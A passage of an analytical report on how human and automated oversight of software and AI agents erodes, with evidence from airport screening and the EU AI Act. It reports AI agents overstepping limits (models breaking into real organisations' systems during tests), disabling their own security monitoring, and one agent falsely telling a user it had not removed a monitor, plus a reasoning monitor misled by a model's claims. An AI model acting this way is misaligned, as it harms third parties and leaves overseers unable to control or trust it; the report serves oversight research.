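None of the four updates used the twenty-first input, so they would have worked whether or not the fault existed. Their success left the odds of a fault unchanged, as would four thousand successes of the same kind. If each update had carried a 50% chance of using the input, and so of crashing if the fault existed, four successes would have cut the odds of a fault to a sixteenth of their original value.

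CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and changed the program so that it could no longer read past the end of its inputs. It also added tests that use a specific value in every field, and began testing every new update before release instead of relying on the test of the first one. Updates now go to a small group of machines before larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to install them. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

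The staged release probably matters most, because it can limit the damage from a fault nobody thought to test for. If the July update had first gone to 1% of the machines it eventually affected, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike's account describes an original design error more than drift. The mismatch had been there since February, and the company reports no earlier period in which it checked these updates more thoroughly. Nobody had seen and accepted a warning sign, which Vaughan's account would require, and the reviews don't mention a rule that staff had stopped following. Rasmussen's model fits a little better, because these updates are meant to respond quickly to new attacks and a staged release takes time. The record of success that CrowdStrike cited for trusting the process did grow between March and July.

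A technical review by the company could easily miss drift, because it explains which checks failed but not whether anyone had proposed a staged release earlier, or how deadlines and staffing affected the decision.

### Open connections in Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. These computers are supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had reached the internet in some of the exercises and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the connection was open.

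Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, across the three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the access. In August, Anthropic found that its search had missed some transcripts, which revealed a fourth incident from January. At least one environment had therefore been open to the internet about six months before anyone noticed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

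Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It watched some high-risk tests live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance.

This looks like a single misunderstanding that lasted because nobody tested whether the computers were isolated. It resembles the situation Snook described, since each organisation depended on an arrangement that neither had verified. But practical drift also requires a routine that once matched the rule and later moved away from it, and Anthropic doesn't describe either side verifying the isolation and then stopping.

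But the danger had grown. In Rasmussen's terms, the accident boundary had moved closer even though the organisation had not changed what it was doing. Anthropic began these tests in February 2025 with 40 exercises and a much weaker model. A misconfigured connection probably mattered less when the model was less able to exploit it. Anthropic now says that a test containing only fictional targets can look low-risk even though a capable agent is a substantial threat in itself.

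Anthropic at first considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure. It revised this view in September after concluding that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. A monitor can be misled in the same way. Anthropic found that a new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The permission checker in Claude Code, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic tested.

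### Training tasks that arrived faster than anyone could vet them

Anthropic's review of its training tasks is a better example of drift. Models learn partly by attempting many automatically scored tasks, and a flawed task can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic had gradually expanded its checks from a few automated detectors to a review of every task, but by spring 2026 it was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each task the software flagged, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could remove them.

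This is close to what Rasmussen's model predicts. Tasks still had to be reviewed and the software still flagged problems, but the workload had grown beyond what the people responsible for acting on those problems could handle. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether these mistaken dismissals became more common as the workload grew, which would be the clearest sign that reviewers were scrutinising tasks less.

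In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and let each one back in only after it was fixed. This was three months before the company learned of the break-ins, so people can evidently notice drift without an accident. A growing gap between the number of tasks produced and the number staff can vet is fairly simple to measure.

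The pause may have come too late to prevent all the harm. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect control of training tasks contributed to the break-ins, although a later investigation found no single root cause. The company is describing its own conduct and has an interest in showing that it noticed the problem and acted.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a different part of Anthropic's safeguards in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's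 safeguards or training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who relied on the published report would therefore have been somewhat too confident in the monitoring.

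The review is evidence of a weak control, but it can't show drift, because it describes the monitoring at one point in time. The monitoring may have been improving from an even weaker start. To find out, METR or someone else would have to test it repeatedly in the same way. The explanation for the low risk is still worrying. If limited capability keeps the risk down, the risk will rise as models become more capable unless the safeguards improve, even if nobody weakens them.

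METR's own check had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to the company's comments. Outside supervision of Anthropic seems to be getting stronger, since METR expects different terms in future and its separate investigation of the break-ins gives it access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees.

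### Agents that turned off their own monitoring

In each case so far, people made or overlooked the decisions that weakened a check. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which a coding agent made such a decision during a routine job for the company. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes how one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing some software. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to stop the alerts too.

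The other agent was moving a program to a new system and removed the program's connection to the monitoring software so that the result would match an example. It then told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. In both cases the agent considered whether to keep the safeguard and took an ordinary coding instruction as permission to weaken it.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company didn't class these incidents among its most severe. OpenAI suggests that the agents may simply have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. Its uncertainty is reasonable, since an agent could have acted this way because it misunderstood an instruction or because it tends to avoid monitoring. In the second case, the false denial makes the innocent explanation somewhat harder to accept.

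Taken separately, the two cases are individual errors. An agent that misreads an instruction during one job hasn't drifted from an established routine, and OpenAI's staff didn't choose to go without the alerts. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. If many programs lose their monitors like this, the result is the same as with practical drift, and the organisation has a rule that everything is monitored and a growing number of programs that aren't. An agent can remove a monitor in an afternoon, while people usually take months to develop a new routine.

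A supervisor would also find the loss hard to notice, because a program with no monitor produces no alerts, just like a program with no problems. In the second case, a developer who believed the agent's specific assurance would have thought the monitor was still there. A monthly count of the programs actually connected to the monitoring software would show whether OpenAI had a few isolated errors or a gradual loss of coverage, without relying on agents' reports.

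## What keeps human supervision effective?

A reviewer who has stopped reading changes still signs off on every one, so a monthly count that would reveal a missing monitor won't reveal her inattention. A company can try to restore her attention or arrange the work so that less depends on it. Some evidence supports both approaches, but most of it comes from airports, flight simulators and psychology laboratories, and hardly anyone has tested either approach on permission prompts.

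### Fewer, larger decisions

Users can approve an agent's plan once instead of approving each command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, and Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. This is plausible because a plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before any work is done, and concerns what the agent should achieve, which the user knows best.

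But people also reject plans over matters of taste, such as preferring a different software library. A plan also contains many decisions. If a user would object to 3% of individual decisions and a plan contains 16 of them, she will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of plans without reading any part more carefully than she reads a prompt. To measure scrutiny, Anthropic would have to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many users notice it. Even a well-reviewed plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. The plan is still a good place to list what the agent mustn't touch, since explicit limits made permission checkers much more accurate in the study by Yang and colleagues.

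Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how often an agent should stop for confirmation. They first watched eight people use agents and found a recurring pattern. People confirmed whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time all this takes. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

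*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *F* + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *c* is the time a check takes, *P* is the chance that every step since *i* was right, and *q*(*m*) is the chance that the first error came at step *m*. *D* is the time to find that error, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time to redo steps *m* to *j*. *V* is the expected time for the rest of the task if the user checks at the best points from then on. The sum runs over every step where the first error could be, and the model works backwards from the last step.

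As a simplified example, suppose a task has ten steps that each take the agent 20 seconds and go right 90% of the time. A check after step 5 takes ten seconds of the user's time. If the agent has made a mistake by then, the check saves it from redoing steps 6 to 10, which would take 100 seconds. The chance of such a mistake is 41%, so the check saves 41 seconds on average and is well worth the user's time. If each step goes right 99% of the time, the check saves only about five seconds on average, which is less than it takes, so the model would not include it.

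Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds when people checked only at the end to 229 seconds. Nearly all of this reduction came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

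The model leaves out too much for security work. It counts only time and assumes that the user judges every checkpoint correctly, although participants in the preliminary study failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. If users notice only half of the mistakes at a check, the 41 seconds in the example fall to about 20. The model also removes checks as agents become more reliable, even if the few remaining errors are disastrous, because it counts the time needed to redo work but not the harm done by, for example, a leaked password. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting money and risk as well as time, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

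### Test cases hidden in the work

Airports test whether X-ray screeners are still paying attention through threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately that it was a test, and the system records whether she caught it. At many airports, European rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass an exam before they return to the machine.

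The projected threats may also make real ones easier to find by making threats less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search arrays of L shapes for a T that appeared in only 10% of them. When they scattered 50 test arrays among the 250 real ones, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

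However, the benefit was limited to the kinds of targets used in the tests. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the tests. They got no better at finding a letter that had never appeared. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the usual test target, which may explain the limited benefit. If a company's fake prompts all involve deleting files, its developers may get better at spotting deletions but not at spotting a command that uploads a password.

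The students were also tested often, with one test for every five real arrays. A developer who answers a hundred prompts a day would need 20 fake ones to match that rate. Airports use far fewer. In one field study, projected threats made up about 2% of the images. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, though part of the improvement could have come from screeners finding the job more engaging.

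Projected threats can also look fake, and catching a fake-looking threat doesn't show that a screener would catch a real one. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of projected threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that when 51 screeners there rated 600 of the images, 34% were found to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene. For example, a weapon might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

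Undercover tests can produce very different results. Good Morning America mentions a report that American screeners failed 95% of the time to stop government testers smuggling weapons or explosives. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 88%, because the testers were challenging a whole checkpoint in another country. Scores can also mislead. *Aviation Security* (2016), from the US government's audit office (GAO), reported that the national records of projected-threat results were incomplete in every year it examined, from 2009 to 2014. The screening agency had also found that results from one of its covert testing programmes probably overstated how well screeners did.

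A software company could repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own developers by occasionally planting a dangerous command and revealing it right after the developer responds. Over several months, the tests would show how often a developer lets through dangerous commands of those kinds during ordinary work.

It takes surprisingly few tests to expose a very poor reviewer. If someone catches a share *r* of dangerous commands, the chance that she catches exactly *k* out of *n* is

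C(*n*, *k*) × *r*ᵏ × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose a company wants to tell a reviewer who catches 14% from one who catches 50%. It gives each of them 18 test prompts and sets a pass mark of six. Adding up the chances for six or more catches, the weaker reviewer passes by luck about 3% of the time, and the stronger one fails about 5% of the time. At two test prompts a day, the company has its answer in nine working days.

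Finer distinctions require many more test prompts. Someone who catches 30% would pass that test nearly half the time, and separating 14% from 20% with similar confidence takes over 400. A company that wants to know whether a new prompt design has helped a little will therefore have to pool results across a team.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a person who misses a planted error, which they call a "canary", could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to rate staff, and that people may start working to raise their scores. A developer who learns to recognize canaries can get a perfect score without reviewing the rest of the work carefully.

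### Auditing a random sample

Test prompts measure people, but a company also needs to know how often its automated control is wrong. Someone can check this by re-examining a sample of the control's decisions. If the control's miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* dangerous cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. When *m* is 1%, that chance falls below 5% at 299 cases. An auditor who examines about 300 dangerous cases and finds that the control stopped them all can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If she finds one miss, she needs 473 cases to reach the same conclusion.

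Every one of those cases has to be dangerous, because the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the checker allows. An audit of 300 random approvals instead measures the share of approvals that are dangerous. In the invented counts from the start of this report, a checker allowed 934 actions, three of them dangerous, and blocked 17 other dangerous ones, so it missed 3 of 20, or 15%. An auditor who draws 300 of the 934 approvals at random has a 31% chance of finding nothing wrong. A clean result would also be compatible with as many as seven dangerous approvals, a miss rate of 29%.

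If one action in 200 is dangerous, the auditor has to read about 60,000 randomly chosen actions to find 300 dangerous ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers using the best prompt took 33 seconds per review. At that rate, the auditor would need 550 hours.

The auditor can do this with less work. Blocks are few, so she can check them all, and she can sample more heavily among approvals that look risky, such as deletions and uploads, if she corrects for this when calculating the overall rate. She can also plant known dangerous actions, in which case she needs only the 300. Like guns projected onto baggage X-rays, however, planted cases test only for dangers somebody thought of. Heavier sampling of real decisions can find surprises, but only if the auditor recognises them, and like the reviewer the control replaced, she is searching for something rare in a long series of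 harmless cases.

An audit also comes after the event, so it can justify trusting the control next month but can't undo last month's leak.

### Returning control at intervals

Another way to keep people alert to a machine's errors is to have them do its job now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants spent three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught few of its failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they detected significantly more of its failures. The takeover helped whether everyone took a turn or only the people who had been monitoring poorly.

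Ten minutes out of 90 is a fairly small amount of time, but the benefit would have to last much longer than the rest of one experiment to be useful at work. Doing the task may help because it reminds people what normal readings look like, or simply because it breaks the routine. People in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also seemed more careful for a short while after a visible failure.

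The idea suits some security work better than others. An analyst could work through one morning's alerts each week without the AI's verdicts, to practise the judgement she needs to overrule it. Putting a developer back on manual permission prompts for ten minutes is less promising, because Anthropic's testers did badly at that task. The developer might learn more from doing a risky job herself, such as a database migration, and deciding at each step what could go wrong.

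### Accountability and forced deliberation

People may check automated systems more carefully if they expect to be held accountable for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer omission and commission errors than those who weren't accountable. In an earlier study by Skitka, participants who were only told to check every directive did no better than the others.

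What people are accountable for evidently matters. A developer held accountable only for how much she ships has a reason to approve quickly. Accountability may also affect professionals less than students. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable had no clear effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In an experiment mentioned by Becker and colleagues, video-recording searchers improved their detection overall but did not reduce how much more often they missed rare targets than common ones.

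Unlike accountability, which works on motivation, forced deliberation changes the steps a person has to go through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw its advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. All three groups followed some wrong advice, but less often than people who got the advice with an explanation straight away. They also liked a design less the more it helped, so a software company that adopts the more effective designs risks displeasing its users.

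Later work suggests that making a decision before seeing an automated system's answer can make people rely on the system less without helping them tell when it is wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had veterinary radiologists record a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's. The radiologists became less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In security, that could mean fewer missed threats but more legitimate activity blocked.

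A permission prompt gives the reviewer little chance to decide before seeing a recommendation, because the agent's request is itself the recommendation. A compulsory wait is easy to add, but ten seconds on each of a hundred daily prompts adds up to about 17 minutes, and a developer can spend the wait looking at another window. According to Becker and colleagues, forcing searchers to wait before they answered also failed to remove the effect of rarity. Mitchell and colleagues propose instead asking the reviewer a question, such as what assumption her approval rests on, and only at high-stakes moments. That restriction is sensible because people stop noticing a warning that never changes, and a reviewer asked the same question fifty times a day would soon give the same answer every time.

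### Rest, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues also list remedies that an organisation can apply without touching the software:

- Breaks, and shifts that divide a long job among several people.
- Rotation between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI.
- Regular practice at the underlying work without AI.
- Training in what kinds of error to expect and in noticing one's own fatigue.
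- Rewards for careful review, and reviewers who don't gain from an approval.

The list draws on research on automation and human-computer interaction, and it was not tested on people who supervise agents. Several items are appealing because they still work after the reviewer's judgement has slipped. For example, a scheduled break doesn't depend on her noticing that she needs one.

Breaks have the most direct evidence of any measure, but it is weaker than one might expect. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) compared screeners who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes with others who worked for an hour without stopping, and found no decrease in performance in either group. The screeners without breaks reported more distress, which is still a good reason to provide them.

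*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), a four-month field study by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, measured how well 22 screeners at an international airport detected projected threats while working for up to an hour at a time. The hit rate held steady when the flow of bags was low or average, and fell over time only when the flow was high, as screeners sped up to cope. The paper cites an earlier study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of projected threats at first and 87% after half an hour.

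The screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about people who have to keep working. Still, it suggests that limiting the pace of review may protect its quality better than limiting the hours. A developer who gets prompts from five agents at once might benefit more from running only two than from taking a break.

In Buser and colleagues' model of the hit rate, differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation, while time on task, workload, time of day and date together accounted for 1.8%. A company may therefore gain more from identifying who reviews well and giving those people the important decisions than from adjusting work schedules.

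The value of practicing without AI is hard to judge because little is known about how fast security skills decay, but it does mean giving up the time the tool would save. Keeping the reviewer separate from the person who benefits is a sound principle, but coding agents break it by design because the developer who answers the approval prompt also wants the task finished.

### Limits that need no attention

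Some safeguards work even if nobody is looking. A sandbox stops a program from reaching the network whether or not its user reads the prompt. A narrow credential, such as a password that lets a program read a database but not change it, blocks a deletion that someone approved by mistake. In the example of the agent that asked to delete branches from a team's server, the developer's careless hundredth approval would have done no damage if the agent's credential had been read-only.

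The general rule is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes it among ten principles for managing agents. The list also includes human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent, so the report evidently doesn't treat technical limits as a complete substitute for people. It cautions that the evidence behind the ten principles varies a good deal in maturity.

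Making actions reversible reduces the damage from a mistake, not its likelihood. Suppose that deleting a certain database would create 1,000 hours of work for a company. A reviewer who catches half of such deletions halves the expected loss. A backup that lets staff restore the data in an hour cuts the loss by 99.9%, and it works just as well when reviewers are tired. But a backup can't make a stolen customer list secret again, so a company has to prevent leaks by restricting what an agent can read and where it can send data.

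People loosen these limits when they get in the way. An agent that can't reach the network can't download a package, so somebody has to grant an exception, and people in a hurry grant broad ones, such as the rules allowing any "python" command. Limits can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic and its testing partner both mistakenly thought that their security tests were cut off from the internet. A technical limit doesn't need attention each time an agent acts, but it does need checking when it is set up and whenever the system around it changes. Software does this kind of checking well. For example, a small program can try every night to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

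### Should people approve routine actions at all?

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat the needs of reviewers as seriously as the abilities of agents. They doubt that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because tired people don't read explanations closely and may trust the agent more merely because it offers one.

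Their most original argument is that if AI companies treat a user's approval as evidence that an agent did well, careless approvals can teach agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then become more careless still. This worry is reasonable, but so far it is a hypothesis. Better reviewing could break the loop, but companies could also stop using approvals as a training signal.

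Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness, arguing that its checker should take over because prompts burden users with security in the middle of other work and the checker catches far more dangerous commands than they do. A second test by Hossain and colleagues, without human reviewers, also supports automated checks. When the researchers had software trace where each file's contents came from and block violations automatically, the share of attacks that caused real harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, which completed only slightly less legitimate work. However, the software enforced a written policy, which many users never supply.

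The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither defends showing people a hundred identical prompts a day. Mitchell and colleagues' inventory includes fixed limits on what an agent may do alone, automatic checks before human review, and the review of finished batches instead of single steps. Anthropic still tells people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The main disagreement is whether someone who no longer handles routine cases can handle exceptional ones well. Bainbridge's old argument that a person who rarely decides anything loses their sense of what is normal supports Mitchell and colleagues. But the evidence that approving routine cases keeps people sharp is weak. Anthropic's testers, for example, got worse as the prompts went on.

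That favours taking people out of routine approval wherever technical limits already keep the possible damage small, and using some of the time saved for the few decisions that remain. This makes reviewers harder to test, because a developer who gets only two prompts a week sees too few ordinary requests to disguise a fake one. If the company added two test prompts a week, it would take nine weeks to reach 18. But half of the developer's prompts would then be dangerous by design, and she would have time to read them. Hossain's reviewers caught three quarters of the unsafe requests under similar conditions.

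## Can a legal duty of human oversight prevent the drift?

A company that tests its reviewers by choice can stop when it gets busy, but a legal duty is harder to drop. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, includes a duty of human oversight among its stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. That duty doesn't apply yet, and it will cover few of the security controls discussed so far.

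### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 deals mainly with providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system and put it on the market. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider can also identify measures for the customer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to do five things:

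- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. In Skitka's experiment, briefing participants about the bias did not reduce omission errors. A regulator can check that a manual mentions the bias, but can hardly check whether a reviewer has it in mind while working. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the law for concentrating on providers, which leaves it poorly equipped to deal with design and context as causes of the bias.

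The context is largely up to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the third paragraph of *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review in a day, so a deployer could argue that it had met the duty whether each person reviewed 40 decisions a day or 400.

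### Which systems it covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use, as listed in Annex III, or because it is part of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for both groups nine days before the first were due to apply, but left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| Group | Examples | Original date | Current date |
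|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | Hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Security tools normally fall outside both groups. Annex III covers the "safety components" of critical infrastructure, such as a gas network, but Recital 55 in the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law, so a permission checker in a coding agent or an alert filter in a SOC is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

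Some tools are harder to classify. Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, which might include a tool that scores employees to find a disloyal insider. Under the 2026 amendment, a safety component can be anything whose failure endangers people or property, and a company might use one control to block both intruders and physically dangerous commands. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

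A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This exemption is badly suited to preventing drift, because reviewers can stop reading a system's decisions even if its design never changes.

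The duty in Article 4, on "AI literacy", does cover ordinary security tools. Since February 2025 it has applied to every organisation that provides or uses AI at work. It originally required these organisations to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about the systems they used. Since July 2026 it has required only measures to support the development of that knowledge, and it expressly doesn't require anyone to guarantee a particular level. A company could probably comply by running a course on automation bias, even if its reviewers performed badly afterwards.

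### Do oversight rules assume an ability that people lack?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against such rules. Green surveyed 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials be free to overrule it, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He compared these policies with experiments on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them. They struggle to tell good advice from bad, and their corrections often make decisions worse.

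Green argues that such policies are worse than useless because they let a government adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise hesitate to use, as long as an official oversees it. If the official can't catch the algorithm's errors, the oversight protects nobody, but it makes the algorithm look acceptable and gives the government someone to blame. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

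The survey establishes what policies require, but the claim about human ability rests on separate experiments. Many of these involved predictions about people, such as whether a defendant would return to court, which are often harder than judging whether a command will delete a database. In the security experiments described earlier, reviewers caught between about one in seven and three in four dangerous requests, depending largely on the conditions, so the claim that people can't review security decisions is too strong. But a rule that ignores those conditions relies on an ability that many reviewers won't have.

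Defenders of oversight duties can reply that a law can require measured performance as well as a person's presence. European aviation rules already do this for many airport screeners, who must retrain if they catch too few projected threats. Article 9 of the AI Act takes a similar approach to machines by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act draw on research into automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, and these could explain how deployers should test their reviewers.

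### A click for every action

Suppose a gas supplier uses an AI system to adjust the pressure in its pipes and prevent dangerous surges. An engineer must click to confirm each adjustment, and the company logs each click with the engineer's name and the time. Last year the log recorded 40,000 adjustments and 28 refusals. The company has never measured how many unsafe adjustments its engineers catch.

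This system would probably be high-risk, and the company could produce substantial evidence that it complies. Its engineers are trained and have the authority to refuse, its manual warns of automation bias, and the system has a stop button and a complete log. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams with much less evidence, who point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough.

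But the log can't show whether the oversight works, because the 28 refusals could be nearly all of the unsafe adjustments or a small fraction of them. Article 14 is little help, because it requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, and this system might meet that requirement even if nobody was paying attention. The inspector could argue that an engineer with three seconds per decision lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but would have no catch rate to support the argument.

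Green's objection fits this company well. The clicks make the system look supervised, and after an accident people could use the log to find an engineer to blame.

Suppose the law required the company to show that its engineers catch more than half of unsafe adjustments. The company could measure this by hiding test cases in the engineers' ordinary work and blocking them from reaching the pipes.

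A duty like this would remove the false reassurance, since the company could no longer present a log of clicks as evidence of supervision. It would also give the company an incentive to choose easy tests, so an outsider would need to set or check them. The duty wouldn't make anyone better at the job. If the engineers kept failing, the company would have to slow the work down, limit what the system can do, or stop using it. Green's proposal would have much the same result, because he also wants evidence that oversight works. But he also wants someone to justify using the system at all before that, and a catch rate can't settle whether its use is justified.

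The duty would still not cover most of the cases in which researchers have measured drift. A software company that logged a click for every action its coding agent took, for example, would normally have no obligations under Articles 14 and 26.

### What international experts and governments advise

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the evidence with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, but it describes keeping a human in the loop as often impractical, because some decisions happen too fast and people tend to trust AI more than they should.

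In one experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Approving a permission prompt is similarly easier than refusing it, because approving takes one keypress and refusing usually means working out what the agent should do instead. A law that requires a click doesn't change that difference in effort.

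Bengio and colleagues also report that after several months of working with AI, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. If security reviewers lose skill in a similar way, a deployer that checks an overseer's competence only on appointment could end up with one who is no longer competent. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills" as a possible remedy, in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too much on AI.

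International experts met in Singapore in May 2026 and set out ten principles for managing agents. They consider it impossible for people to approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and they accept batch review and AI-assisted oversight. They also note that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability.

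The same experts would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible if the agent's measured rate of dangerous actions is low, but relaxing them only because nothing has gone wrong lately is how drift happens. CrowdStrike's four successful releases looked like proof of reliability, although none of them could have revealed the fault.

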